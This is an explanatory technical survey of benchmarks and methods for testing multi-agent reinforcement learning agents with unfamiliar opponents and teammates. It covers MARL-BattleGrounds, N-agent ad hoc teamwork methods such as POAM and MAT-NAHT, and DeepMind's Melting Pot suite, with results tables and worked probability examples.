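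A larger set of opponents reduces the reward for exploiting any one of them. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes several later football agents that trained with pools of opponents or in leagues of saved policies. One of them, TiZero, achieved a higher skill rating than its predecessor TiKick, which had learned partly by imitation. A pool only helps if its members have different weaknesses, since agents are still rewarded for a tactic that works against all of them.

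### MARL-BattleGrounds: five classes and many opponents

In MARL-BattleGrounds, built by Hawili and colleagues, two teams of up to five agents fight each other. Each agent belongs to one of five classes. Killing an opponent earns one point, or two if the opponent dies near its own end of the map. The first team to reach 20 points wins, and a game undecided after 300 steps is a draw.

| Class | Health | Ordinary ability | Strongest ability |
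|---|---|---|---|
| Mage | 80 | 13 damage at range 3 | Increases its own damage by half for 5 steps |
| Warrior | 200 | 8 damage at range 1.5 | Charges at a distant enemy and stuns it for 1 step |
| Hunter | 100 | 6 damage at range 3.5 | Stuns an enemy for 4 steps, unless damage breaks the stun |
| Rogue | 100 | 12 damage at range 1.5 | Deals 36 damage and halves the target's healing for 4 steps |
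| Priest | 100 | Heals 8 at range 3 | Restores an ally to full health |

As in HeMAC, agents need one another because they have different abilities. In the standard match, each team has one agent of every class, so the teams differ only in their policies.

The benchmark has three scripted opponents, TDM-Alpha, TDM-Beta and TDM-Gamma, which receive only the information a learned agent would have. Hawili and colleagues also trained six baselines with different methods. They plan to release the frozen policies, including versions saved during training, which would give other researchers opponents of many strengths.

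The baselines trained against the learner's current policy in 60% of games, one of its 12 most recent saved versions in 20%, one of six frozen MAPPO policies in 15%, and Alpha or Beta in the remaining 5%. No opponent with a permanently fixed policy appeared in more than about 2.5% of games, so a baseline had little to gain from specialising against one of them.

After 40 million steps of training, all six baselines lost to the scripts, by an average of between 1.7 and 12.5 points per game. Recurrent IPPO, a version of IPPO with memory, became the strongest baseline. It lost to all three scripts at 40 million steps but won 579 of 600 games against them at 250 million. The other baselines improved too, and all six first won half their games against the scripts after between 51 and 166 million steps. If training had stopped at 40 million steps, the scripts would have looked too strong for current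 methods.

Alpha and Beta were in the training mix, but Gamma was not. Recurrent IPPO played 200 games against each script and failed to win 21 of the 600, so it beat Gamma in at least 179 games. In a separate set of games, it beat Gamma by an average of 7.6 points, Alpha by 7.7 and Beta by 8.0.

This is good evidence that the policy can handle an unfamiliar script from the same source, but weaker evidence about other opponents, because all three scripts come from the same designers. Gamma was also not entirely held out, since Hawili and colleagues included it in the validation games they used to choose which saved version of each policy to enter.

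The six baselines and three scripts were then rated on the Elo scale used in chess, with the average fixed at 1,200. Recurrent IPPO came first with 1,441, and all six baselines ranked above the scripts. Only one trained policy per method was rated, so another training run might change the order. The confidence intervals show only how much ratings would vary if the same policies played more games.

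From January 2027, new entrants will play the nine strongest systems each month, and any entrant rated above the weakest of the nine will replace it. The existing nine will face opponents that did not exist when they were trained. But because the average rating stays at 1,200, a frozen policy's rating can fall as stronger systems join, even though it plays as before.

### What is new in each test

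Hawili and colleagues ran several tests with recurrent IPPO. They differ in which parts of the situation were absent from its training.

| Test | Map | Starting position | Opponents | Teammates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches against scripts | New | Usual | Two familiar, one new | Familiar |
| Endgames | New | New | Familiar | Familiar |
| Matches with one replaced teammate | New | Usual | Familiar and new | One new |
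| Matches against a person | New | Usual | New | Familiar |
| Matches alongside a person | New | Usual | New | One new |

The benchmark has 52 hand-designed maps, of which 42 are for training, 5 for validation and 5 for testing. Hawili and colleagues compared it with 16 other multi-agent benchmarks and games and found none that held out maps for evaluation in this way. The 579 wins came on the test maps, so the policy had not simply memorised where the walls were. However, the researchers report no matching results on the training maps, so we can't tell how much the change of map reduced performance.

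A new map can also affect the opponent. Hawili and colleagues excluded one validation map because the scripts failed to navigate around its obstacles, and wins there would have reflected that failure. A higher win rate on a new map may therefore mean that the script performs worse there.

### Endgames that no system solved

Each of the eight endgames starts from a nearly lost position on a map that is not among the 52. The tested team has 5 to 10 steps to win against Alpha or Beta. For each endgame, Hawili and colleagues have at least one winning sequence of moves, 3 to 8 steps long, and have checked that it works against the script.

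In one endgame, the Hunter has to trap the enemy Rogue and then stop attacking it, since any damage would free it. The Priest, with only 1 point of health left, keeps healing the Hunter, who serves as bait for the enemy Warrior. The Mage meanwhile kills the enemy Mage and the trapped Rogue, and finishes off the Warrior after it charges.

Each of the nine rated systems played each of the eight endgames 256 times. Together they won 23 of 18,432 games, and none solved an endgame. In four of the endgames, every system lost every game. No system won any endgame significantly more often than a team that chose legal moves at random.

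The number of games makes the evidence look larger than it is. Five of the nine systems never choose actions at random, and neither do the scripts they faced, so each system's 256 attempts at an endgame were identical. All 23 wins came from the other four systems, which played 8,192 games. Their success rate of 0.3% still leaves little doubt about the result.

The positions are a more likely cause of the learned systems' failure than unfamiliar opponents. A normal game begins with healthy agents at opposite ends of the map, and a policy that plays well from there may seldom have to rescue a teammate with 1 point of health on the next step. Unfamiliar opponents cannot explain the failure, because the systems had trained against Alpha and Beta, and recurrent IPPO regularly beat both in full matches.

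Hawili and colleagues designed the endgames to test skills such as planning several steps ahead, and suggest that a failure shows which skill is missing. But in five of the endgames, 12,767 of 12,793 losses came within two steps, usually because the opponents killed the weakest teammate at once. The teams hardly ever reached the later part of the plan, so these games give little information about whether they could have carried it out.

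The endgames also share a weakness with the original SMAC. A team could win by repeating a memorised sequence of actions without observing anything, because the starting position is always the same and both the game and the scripts are deterministic. To prevent this, the tournament rules forbid entrants to train on the endgames. Small random changes to the starting positions would make memorising harder, but the researchers would have to check that each new version could still be won.

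### Unfamiliar teammates

Hawili and colleagues tested recurrent IPPO with unfamiliar teammates by replacing one member of its team with an agent of the same class from another baseline. They did this for all five classes and all five other baselines, which made 25 teams. They also replaced the member of each class with a random agent, to control for that member's importance. LeRoy and Kolb's HeMAC test did not include this control.

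The table shows the published results averaged over classes and opponents. The last column compares the stranger's distance from its new teammates with the distance between agents of its class and their teammates in its original team.

| Source of the replacement | Points lost per game | Change in distance from teammates (map units) |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent MAPPO | 1.2 | −0.08 |
| Recurrent QMIX | 2.1 | +0.02 |
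| IPPO without memory | 3.2 | +0.30 |
| MAPPO without memory | 4.1 | +0.58 |
| PQN-VDN | 4.1 | +1.37 |
| Random agent | 10.5 | Not given |

The original team beat its opponents by 4.4 points on average, so one unfamiliar agent from either of the two worst-fitting baselines removed nearly all of its advantage. Of the 25 unfamiliar learned agents, 24 made the team worse. All five baselines still did much better than a random agent, so they contributed something useful.

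Weaker play cannot fully explain why a replacement lowers the team's score, because PQN-VDN, a simpler relative of QMIX, came second in the tournament and yet lowered the score as much as any other baseline. Hawili and colleagues think that position matters more. The Priest's healing and the protective effects of other classes reach only nearby teammates, and within each class, the replacements that stood further away lowered the score more. This is a correlation, however, and an agent that fits in badly for other reasons might also end up further away.

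The other four agents did not adapt. They stood within 0.12 map units of their usual distances, and the Priest healed most unfamiliar teammates less well than it had healed the agents they replaced. This is unsurprising, because recurrent IPPO had trained against many opponents but only alongside copies of itself. It did well against an unfamiliar script but badly with unfamiliar teammates, which suggests that training against varied opponents does not prepare an agent for varied teammates.

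The unfamiliar teammates were all trained with methods other than recurrent IPPO. Hawili and colleagues did not replace a team member with one from a separate run of recurrent IPPO, so the test can't show how much of the drop in performance comes from the difference in method and how much would occur between any two teams trained separately.

### An expert as opponent and teammate

The only human player tested was the game's lead developer, who controlled all five agents and could think for as long as necessary before each move. This expert beat recurrent IPPO in all three games, by 21–4, 20–8 and 21–1.

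The main difference was timing. The expert used 89% of the agents' strongest abilities within four steps of a teammate's, compared with about 60% expected by chance. The figure for recurrent IPPO was 57%, so its agents showed no sign of coordinating these abilities. But the expert decided for the whole team, whereas recurrent IPPO's agents each decide separately, so the comparison mixes human skill with the advantage of central control. A team of five people would have been a fairer match for recurrent IPPO.

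The expert then played as the Mage alongside four recurrent IPPO agents, against PQN-VDN. This team won two of its three games, by margins within the range that recurrent IPPO achieved without a person. But on a scale from 1 to 7, the expert gave the partnership the lowest rating for fluency, trust and predictability, and gave the highest rating for having done most of the work. The expert reported adapting to the agents, but not the agents adapting in return. Because the expert designed the game and played only three games, the results are little evidence of how other people would fare, but they show that a team can achieve a normal score when only one side adapts.

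## N-agent ad hoc teamwork: varying how many agents are controlled

N-agent ad hoc teamwork (NAHT) varies the number of controlled agents from one episode to the next. When two companies' robots work together, for example, any number of them may be unfamiliar to the rest. In the teammate test on MARL-BattleGrounds, by contrast, one agent in five was unfamiliar. Wang and colleagues defined the problem in 2024 and built a benchmark for it from one particle-world task and four StarCraft battles.

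### A new team for every episode

The definition uses two sets of agents. C contains the controlled agents and U contains the uncontrolled ones. Each episode needs a team of M agents. A sampling procedure, written X(U, C), first draws a number N, which is at least 1 and less than M. It then draws N agents from C and M − N from U. The learning method chooses the parameters θ of the controlled policies to maximise the expected return over all the teams that the procedure might draw:

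$$\max_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{team}\,\sim\,X(U,\,C_\theta)}\big[\,r_0+\gamma r_1+\gamma^2 r_2+\dots+\gamma^T r_T\,\big].$$

C_θ is the set of controlled agents with parameters θ, r_t is the team's shared reward at step t, and T is the last step of the episode. For example, lifting a box in a warehouse may take three robots, and company A's robots may have to do it with one or two of company B's. The learning method cannot influence the draw, which may depend on the situation, as when strong robots are more common near the loading dock. Wang and colleagues assume that the uncontrolled agents do not try to lower the team's return.

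N-agent ad hoc teamwork generalises two older problems. It becomes ordinary cooperative multi-agent learning when N equals M, because there are no uncontrolled teammates, and ad hoc teamwork with a single learner when N is always 1.

### Why one agent at a time is not enough

Wang and colleagues use a small game to show that training one agent to work well with strangers, then copying it as often as needed, can fail. Three agents each choose 0 or 1, and the team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1. Each uncontrolled agent chooses 1 with probability 1/3, independently of the others.

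Suppose first that one agent is controlled and chooses 1 with probability p. The team wins if this agent chooses 0 and exactly one of the others chooses 1, or if it chooses 1 and both others choose 0:

$$(1-p)\cdot 2\cdot\tfrac13\cdot\tfrac23 \;+\; p\cdot\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac23 \;=\; \tfrac49(1-p)+\tfrac49\,p \;=\; \tfrac49.$$

The result does not depend on p, so every policy is optimal.

Now suppose that two agents are controlled and both use the same p. The team wins if exactly one of them chooses 1 and the uncontrolled agent chooses 0, or if both choose 0 and the uncontrolled agent chooses 1:

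$$2p(1-p)\cdot\tfrac23 \;+\; (1-p)^2\cdot\tfrac13 \;=\; (1-p)\left(\tfrac13+p\right).$$

The derivative, 2/3 − 2p, is zero at p = 1/3, where the probability of winning is again 4/9. But two controlled agents can do better by taking different roles. If one always chooses 0 and the other chooses 1 with probability q, the team wins with probability (1 − q)/3 + 2q/3 = 1/3 + q/3. This is greatest at q = 1, where it equals 2/3.

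| What the two controlled agents do | Probability of winning |
|---|---|
| Both always choose 1 | 0 |
| Both always choose 0 | 1/3 |
| Both choose 1 with probability 1/3 | 4/9 |
| One always chooses 0, the other always chooses 1 | 2/3 |

All the individual policies in this table score 4/9 in a test with one controlled agent, so the test cannot show which of them will work when copied, or which pair will work together.

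The failure doesn't depend on the uncontrolled agents choosing 1 with probability exactly 1/3, although the tie between policies does. If that probability were 0.3, a single controlled agent would do best by always choosing 1, which wins 49% of the time, compared with 42% for always choosing 0. Two copies of that agent would lose every game, while a pair with different roles would win 70%. The game proves that the best single agent can do badly when copied to form a group, but not how often this happens in larger tasks.

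Wang and colleagues also trained agents on the game, with 25 rounds per episode and 3 points per win. The best possible average score is 33.3 with one controlled agent and 50 with two. A method that trained only one agent at a time scored 33.4 with one controlled agent, but 22.5 (±8.3) with two agents using copies of the learned policy. When the same method trained with varying numbers of controlled agents, it scored 33.5 with one and 48.9 with two.

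### Teammates from five algorithms

The particle-world task is a variant of tag in which three predators chase one prey. The team earns a point at each step in which at least two predators touch the prey. The prey uses a fixed policy, trained in an earlier study to escape. In three of the four StarCraft battles, 5, 8 or 10 Marines fight an army with one more Marine, and in the fourth, 3 Stalkers fight 5 Zealots. All four are original SMAC battles with fixed starting positions, so a policy may need less information from its observations than it appears to need.

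Wang and colleagues used IQL, VDN, QMIX, IPPO and MAPPO to train whole teams by self-play, then froze these teams and drew the uncontrolled agents from them. In each training episode, the number of controlled agents is equally likely to be any value from 1 to M − 1. The uncontrolled agents in an episode all come from the same frozen team, so they have trained with one another but not with the controlled agents. The benchmark does not test a team with members from three or more sources.

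A frozen team is useful for this test only if its conventions differ from those of other teams. Wang and colleagues checked this by mixing agents from different training runs, and kept only tasks in which mixed teams did clearly worse than unmixed ones. The tasks they rejected include the particle world's Spread task (OpenAI's Cooperative Navigation), which iPLAN adapted. Changing the random seed may therefore produce little unfamiliar behaviour in navigation tasks.

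The table shows average returns, which for mixed teams are averaged over every possible split between the two sources. MAPPO and QMIX here are agents trained in self-play, and QMIX had the best average return with other algorithms' teams in all five tasks. The last column shows POAM-AHT, which trains one agent at a time.

| Task | MAPPO, own team | MAPPO with other algorithms' teams | QMIX with other algorithms' teams | POAM-AHT with all five kinds of team |
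|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predator-prey | 10.6 | 3.4 | 4.4 | 9.1 |
| 5 Marines against 6 | 18.8 | 9.8 | 11.1 | 11.1 |
| 8 Marines against 9 | 19.8 | 14.7 | 16.8 | 14.3 |
| 10 Marines against 11 | 19.9 | 17.1 | 18.3 | 15.9 |
| 3 Stalkers against 5 Zealots | 16.9 | 11.6 | 13.8 | 19.1 |

Conventions matter much more in some tasks than in others. MAPPO loses two thirds of its return in predator-prey but only a seventh in the battle with 10 Marines. Agents can do well in that battle while ignoring who their teammates are, so it is a weak test of adapting to unfamiliar ones.

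Some teammates are also weak. IQL's predators average only 2.0 points with their own team, so a low score alongside them is little evidence about conventions.

POAM-AHT shows signs of the problem in the bit game. In the battle with 10 Marines, a team of only its copies averages 12.2, compared with 15.9 when it plays in mixed teams. The lower score could reflect a failure to coordinate, but the frozen teammates in the mixed teams may also be better fighters.

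### How POAM models its teammates

The full method, policy optimisation with agent modelling (POAM), extends IPPO, as iPLAN does. All controlled agents share one network and receive an index number. A recurrent network, the encoder, turns each agent's own history of observations and actions into a list of numbers that describes the team. Two further networks, the decoders, use this list to predict what every teammate is observing and doing at that moment. If e is the list, o and a are the teammates' actual observations and actions, and ô(e) is the predicted observation, training minimises

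$$\lVert \hat o(e)-o\rVert^2-\log p(a\mid e).$$

The first term penalises wrong predictions of observations, and the second penalises assigning low probability to the actions the teammates took. The policy and the critic both receive e. The method needs the teammates' observations and actions only during training, because the decoders are not used to choose actions.

POAM also uses the uncontrolled agents' experience to train its critic. At the start of training, these frozen agents play better than the learners and so reach situations that the learners would not reach by themselves. The policy learns only from the controlled agents' actions, because PPO's updates are sensitive to data from other policies. In predator-prey and the battle with 5 Marines, the extra data clearly improved both POAM and IPPO-NAHT, a version without the encoder and decoders.

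Late in training, the predictions became more accurate as an episode went on, which suggests that the encoder learns about the current team from its behaviour. In predator-prey, the encoder predicted the actions of uncontrolled agents better than those of controlled agents, whose policies were still changing.

### Results with seen and unseen teammates

Each method trained for 20 million steps in five separate runs. With the teammates used in training, POAM finished with higher returns than the other methods in predator-prey, the battle with 5 Marines and the Stalker battle. IPPO-NAHT finished with about the same returns as POAM in the two larger Marine battles. Mixing the self-play teams also reduced performance least in those two battles, so there was less to gain from recognising a teammate. POAM and POAM-AHT did about equally well with one controlled agent, but POAM did better with any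 larger number.

The main test with unseen teammates used teams trained by the same five algorithms with new random seeds. Both POAM and IPPO-NAHT did worse than with familiar teammates. POAM's lead over IPPO-NAHT was significant in the same three tasks and smaller in the other two. This is evidence that training with only one frozen team from each algorithm can generalise to new teammates from those algorithms.

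In a stricter test, Wang and colleagues trained both methods with MAPPO, QMIX and IQL teammates and tested them with IPPO and VDN teammates. POAM again generally did better. However, each test algorithm is closely related to one used in training, VDN to QMIX and IPPO to MAPPO. The predator-prey results suggest that this matters. VDN agents average 8.7 with QMIX agents but at most 4.4 with the other three kinds, and IPPO agents average 8.8 with MAPPO agents but at most 2.7 with the others. Keeping each related pair together, either in training or in testing, would make the test harder. Neither this test nor the earlier one includes scripted or human teammates.

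### Letting the controlled agents decide together

POAM's agents choose their actions separately, so they can divide roles only through what they learned in training. *Sequence Modeling for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) replaces these separate decisions with a joint one. Its method, MAT-NAHT, uses a transformer, a network that can process sequences of varying length and so handle any number of controlled agents. The transformer receives the recent histories of all the controlled agents and chooses their actions one after another, taking the earlier choices into account. In the bit game, for example, it could choose 1 for the second agent because it had chosen 0 for the first.

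In the Stalker battle, the only task tested, MAT-NAHT achieved higher returns than POAM with new seeds of all five kinds of teammate. It also converged in less than half as many training steps, even though the researchers had improved POAM by giving its critic the observations of all controlled agents. MAT-NAHT had lower returns without the histories, which fits the idea that agents need to watch their teammates for a while to recognise them.

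MAT-NAHT's agents pool their observations when they act, while POAM's policy uses only the acting agent's own observations, so the comparison does not show that transformers are better at modelling unfamiliar teammates. A company could share observations among its own robots this way only if they had a reliable connection.

### Dividing credit with strangers in the team

Because the team shares one reward, a controlled agent may receive credit for an uncontrolled agent's good play. *Shapley Machine* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings among its members. If a controlled agent would earn 2 points alone, an uncontrolled agent would earn 4 alone, and the two would earn 10 together, then cooperation adds 4 points. The rule splits these equally, so the controlled agent's share is 4 and the uncontrolled agent's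 is 6. The Shapley value is the only rule under which the shares add up to the total, interchangeable agents receive equal shares, an agent that adds nothing to any group receives nothing, and an agent's share in two games combined is the sum of its shares in each.

*An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, separates the value that controlled agents produce among themselves from all value that involves an uncontrolled agent. In the example, the first part is 2 points and the second is 4 + 4 = 8, so a method that considered only the first part would miss most of the team's value.

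Shapley Machine changes POAM in three ways. It adjusts each agent's reward by the change in the other agents' estimated values, adds a penalty if the agents' values do not sum to the team's, and limits how many steps ahead the critic's training targets extend. The limit is the number of groups that a team of M agents can form, 2ᴹ − 1, which is 7 for three agents and 31 for five. For larger teams this number exceeds the length of an episode, so Shapley Machine uses the episode length instead.

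The 2025 version beat POAM in predator-prey, the battle with 5 Marines and the Stalker battle, but only matched it in the two larger battles. It is unclear how much of the gain comes from dividing credit, because the reward adjustment has a weight of at most 0.01. A version without either the adjustment or the penalty still beat POAM in the three smaller tasks, which suggests that the shorter horizon accounts for part of the gain. The method was unstable in large teams, and the researchers think this is because errors in the agents' estimated values add up.

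The 2026 experiments suggest that the best rule depends on how unfamiliar the teammates are. With new seeds, the full set of Shapley rules improved POAM in every task except the battle with 10 Marines. With the split by algorithm, a version that did not require the shares to add up to the total did as well or better in most cases. The confidence intervals are wide, partly because each score averages over different numbers of controlled agents.

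### Should the critic receive the strangers' histories?

POAM's critic learns from uncontrolled agents' experience, but when it evaluates a controlled agent, it receives only that agent's history. In *Centralized Critics for N-Agent Ad Hoc Teamwork*, McAlinden, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether a centralised critic should also receive the uncontrolled agents' histories. The policies would still act without those histories.

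The training algorithm scores each action by comparing the return with the critic's estimate. McAlinden and colleagues prove that both kinds of critic give the right score on average if their estimates are accurate. This holds because the policy cannot use the strangers' histories, so its choice of action gives no further information about them. The scores can still vary more by chance with one critic than with the other, and more variation means that learning needs more data.

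The paper's example has two controlled and four uncontrolled agents, and the team earns 1 point if all six choose the same bit. Each uncontrolled agent chooses 0 with probability 0.9 in half the episodes and 0.25 in the other half. The controlled pair chooses two zeros with probability 0.8 and two ones otherwise. The table splits the variance in the judgement of "two zeros" into a part due to chance with a given kind of team and a part due to differences between the two kinds. It also covers a pair that chooses two zeros with probability 0.2. The split is recalculated from the paper's figures.

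| Probability of two zeros | Histories the critic receives | Luck | Differences between teams | Total variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Controlled agents | 0.115 | 0.106 | 0.221 |
| 0.8 | All agents | 0.115 | 0.009 | 0.124 |
| 0.2 | Controlled agents | 0.115 | 0.106 | 0.221 |
| 0.2 | All agents | 0.115 | 0.150 | 0.265 |

(The paper gives 0.281 for the last total, but its own figures add up to 0.265.)

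In the first case, the critic with all histories estimates a high return for teams that favour zeros and a low return for the others. The return from "two zeros" follows the same pattern, so subtracting the estimate removes most of the difference between teams. In the second case, the pair usually chooses ones, so the critic's estimate is higher for teams that favour ones. The return from "two zeros" is lower with those teams, so subtracting the estimate widens the difference.

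McAlinden and colleagues conjecture that the extra histories usually reduce variance on average, because they help most with the actions that the policy chooses most often. For exact critics, and if both methods measure the actual return to the end of the episode, this follows from a short calculation that the paper does not include. Let Q_a be the expected return after action a with a given team, and V the expected return before the action is known. The reduction in variance for action a is

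$$\operatorname{Var}(Q_a)-\operatorname{Var}(Q_a-V)=2\operatorname{Cov}(Q_a,V)-\operatorname{Var}(V).$$

The average of Q_a over actions, weighted by the policy's action probabilities, is V, so the average reduction is 2Var(V) − Var(V) = Var(V), which is never negative. In the example, it is 0.053 in the first case and 0.004 in the second. The benefit is therefore largest when the team's expected return depends strongly on who the strangers are. In practice, critics are inexact, and extra inputs can make them harder to train.

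The experiments mostly favour the critic that uses all histories. McAlinden and colleagues tested both critics with MAT-NAHT and a centralised version of POAM. In Stag Hunt, a grid game in which two agents must act together to catch the most valuable prey, using all histories raised MAT-NAHT's returns by 0.20 to 0.50 points, a significant difference for three of four kinds of teammate. In the battle with 8 Marines, it raised POAM's returns by 0.54 to 1.00 points with all five kinds of teammate, on a scale with a nominal maximum of 20, but made no significant difference for MAT-NAHT. The significance tests compare pairs of controlled and uncontrolled training runs, and many pairs share a run, so the p-values probably overstate the strength of the evidence.

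A critic that receives the uncontrolled agents' histories is practical mainly when the training partners are simulated, because researchers can record everything that a frozen network observes in a simulator. They can't do this for a human driver, and another company may not share its robots' data. The same limitation applies to POAM's decoders.

### Controlled agents with identical bodies

The definition allows controlled agents to have different bodies, but the benchmark does not test this. All the predators are alike, and each StarCraft team consists of one type of unit. Wang and colleagues warn that POAM may do badly when agents differ in kind or a task needs sharply different roles, because all its agents share one network.

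Different bodies would also complicate the sampling. With three identical agents, mixed teams differ only in whether one or two agents are controlled. With three different bodies, it also matters which agents are controlled, so there are six possible mixed teams. An average over those six could hide the fact that a policy works with a fast unfamiliar teammate but fails with a slow one.

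## Melting Pot: testing trained agents among unfamiliar populations

Melting Pot, a suite of tests from DeepMind, places agents among co-players that its designers trained to behave in chosen ways, such as always cooperating or leaving the work to others. The unfamiliar teammates in N-agent ad hoc teamwork, by contrast, come from ordinary training runs, so nobody decides how they behave. In most Melting Pot tasks, the players' interests partly conflict. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduced the suite with 21 tasks and about 85 tests, and *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded it to more than 50 tasks and more than 250 tests.

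### Substrates, populations and scenarios

A *substrate* is the physical part of a task: the map, the objects and the rules for how they move. The *focal population* consists of the agents under test, and the *background population* supplies the uncontrolled agents. A substrate and a background population together make a test *scenario*. Researchers may train their agents in the substrate for as long as they like and by any method, but the agents do not meet the background population until the test, so only the co-players are new to them.

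One substrate can provide very different tests. In Clean Up, seven players earn a point for each apple they eat, but apples grow only while somebody keeps a nearby river clean. The table shows four Clean Up scenarios.

| Focal players | Background players | What the background players do | A good response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | Clean the river and rarely eat | Eat apples |
| 4 | 3 | Eat and never clean | Share the cleaning among the focal players |
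| 3 | 4 | Switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps | Clean while they eat, and eat while they clean |
| 5 | 2 | Clean only while at least two others are cleaning | Start with two cleaners, after which one can stop |

In *resident* scenarios, focal players outnumber background players, and the test is mainly whether the focal players keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In *visitor* scenarios, focal players are the minority and often have to adapt to how the majority behaves. Some scenarios have equal numbers of focal and background players.

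The test fills each focal place with an independent draw from the trained population, so a fixed division of labour is risky. Suppose seven agents train together in Clean Up and only one learns to clean. If a scenario needs four focal players, the chance that none of them is a cleaner is (6/7)⁴, or 54%. Leibo and colleagues intended this penalty because they wanted agents that take on roles in response to what others are doing.

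In a further test, called *universalisation*, copies of one trained agent fill every place, so there are no background players. In a substrate where players must keep two chemical cycles running, agents trained with the OPRE method earned an average of 237.9 when playing with one another but only 1.5 in this test. Each agent had apparently learned only part of the work and relied on others for the rest.

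Version 2.0 added *roles*, which can give players different observations, actions or rewards. In Allelopathic Harvest, for example, eight players earn more from red berries and eight from green ones.

### How the designers make a stranger

The designers decide how they want a bot to behave, then choose a reward that should produce that behaviour. The substrate records events, such as a player eating an apple or hitting another player with a beam, and each event can serve as a reward. A bot rewarded only for collecting "rock" tokens soon becomes a rock specialist. The bot's task is much easier than that of the focal agents, which have to learn from raw images and the ordinary reward.

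Some behaviours need more than one reward. For these, the designers train a network that takes a goal as an extra input, switch the goal at random intervals and reward the network for pursuing the current one. During the test, a short hand-written script chooses the trained network's goals, so the bot is a mixture of a frozen and a scripted agent. One bot made this way cleans in Clean Up only if others do.

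The designers can also imitate an ability that they don't know how to train. In one substrate, two players have to guard the two entrances to a room full of apples, and each must trust the other not to take too many. Leibo and colleagues penalised bots for crossing an invisible line down the middle of the room. Each bot learned to stay on its own side, so it behaves like a trustworthy partner, guarding one entrance and leaving half of the apples alone.

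The bots must also work with focal agents they did not encounter in training, so the designers train some bots alongside agents that receive the ordinary reward, which are likely to resemble the agents under test. Finally, they run each candidate bot for 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed bots and reject it if it does not show the behaviour they rewarded. This check establishes that a bot behaves as intended, but it does not establish that any real unfamiliar agent would behave that way.

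### The score and its normalisation

The main score is the *focal per-capita return*, the average return of the focal players. If F is the set of focal players, m is their number and Rᵢ is the return of player i, it equals

$$\bar R=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i\in F}\mathbb{E}[R_i].$$

The background players affect this average through their behaviour, but their own returns do not count.

Returns differ greatly between scenarios, so the designers rescale them:

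$$\text{score}=\frac{\bar R-\bar R_{\text{worst}}}{\bar R_{\text{best}}-\bar R_{\text{worst}}}.$$

An agent that acts at random usually gets the worst result, and an *exploiter*, trained directly in the test scenario for up to a billion steps, usually gets the best. The exploiter is meant to approximate the best response to the background population. Later teammate suites also set their upper limit this way.

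The attempt sometimes fails. In one scenario of King of the Hill, a contest between two teams of four, the exploiter did no better than the random agent, and both averaged −990.6. Agents trained with V-MPO averaged −155.9. They also lost, but received the top score of 1 because all the other agents lost by more. Agapiou and colleagues list scenarios in ten substrates of version 2.0 where an exploiter did no better than the random agent.

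The lower limit can also be misleading. In the Coins substrate, the random agent's score is so far below zero that every trained method looks good, although Agapiou and colleagues saw from the agents' behaviour that none had learned to cooperate. In a cooking task, the random agent beat all the trained ones because the background cooks were competent and it kept out of their way, while the trained agents interfered.

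### One visitor among seven hare players

In Stag Hunt in the Matrix, eight players collect "stag" and "hare" tokens and then challenge one another with a beam. Let p be the share of stag among one player's tokens and q the share among the other's. The first player earns

$$4pq+2(1-p)=2+p(4q-2).$$

Collecting stag therefore earns more than collecting hare only if more than half of the other player's tokens are stag. Two pure stag players earn 4 points each, and two pure hare players earn 2 each. If a pure stag player meets a pure hare player, the stag player earns nothing and the hare player earns 2. The player who earns less leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps. In a tie, the player who did not fire the beam leaves.

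One scenario places a single focal player among seven background players that mainly collect hare, so the focal player should collect hare too. Another scenario uses seven stag players instead. Leibo and colleagues tested A3C and V-MPO, which are general learning methods, and OPRE, which was designed for multi-agent settings. They also trained a "prosocial" version of each, in which every agent received the group's average reward instead of its own. The table gives average returns and the normalised score for the hare scenario, calculated from those returns.

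| Method | Among themselves | With seven hare players | Normalised score with hare players | With seven stag players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A3C | 29.8 | 28.6 | 0.51 | 34.2 |
| OPRE | 29.5 | 26.4 | 0.47 | 34.1 |
| V-MPO | 26.8 | 20.8 | 0.37 | 29.8 |
| Prosocial A3C | 26.0 | 6.6 | 0.10 | 20.9 |
| Prosocial OPRE | 41.6 | 2.4 | 0.02 | 16.4 |
| Prosocial V-MPO | 25.4 | 3.7 | 0.05 | 18.1 |
| Exploiter | – | 54.4 | 1 | 65.9 |
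| Random | 1.2 | 1.3 | 0 | 2.7 |

Prosocial OPRE did best with other prosocial OPRE agents and worst of the trained methods with hare players. Leibo and colleagues explain that prosocial agents learn only to cooperate and do badly when others don't. The payoffs fit this explanation, because a pure stag player earns nothing from hare players and spends much of the episode out of the game.

The explanation does not cover the last column, where the co-players cooperate and prosocial OPRE still did worst of the trained methods. The rule for ties may be responsible. When two stag players meet, the one who fires stays in the game. During prosocial training, an agent receives the same reward whichever player leaves, so it has little reason to fire first. In the test, only the visitor's own return counts. At 4 points per encounter, 16.4 points correspond to about four encounters. An agent that leaves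 the game after every encounter can have at most five per episode, while the exploiter's 65.9 points require at least 16.

Each figure comes from one training run per method. In version 2.0, which has revised scenarios and three training runs per method, prosocial agents did best in Stag Hunt. The example therefore shows how poorly a training score can predict a test result, but it does not show that sharing rewards always makes agents perform worse with unfamiliar agents.

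### Success in training and success with strangers

When a method's agents performed well with each other, they did not reliably perform well with unfamiliar agents. Some methods produced agents that performed much better with unfamiliar agents than with each other. The table gives four cases from the 2021 results.

| Substrate | Method | Return among themselves | Test | Return in the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
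| Commons Harvest: Closed | V-MPO | 99.4 | 4 visitors among 12 aggressive bots | 81.2 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | Prosocial OPRE | 22.8 | 1 visitor among 7 unconditional cooperators | 5.5 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | OPRE | 7.1 | The same | 28.2 |
| Clean Up | V-MPO | 0.0 | 3 visitors among 4 altruists | 280.5 |

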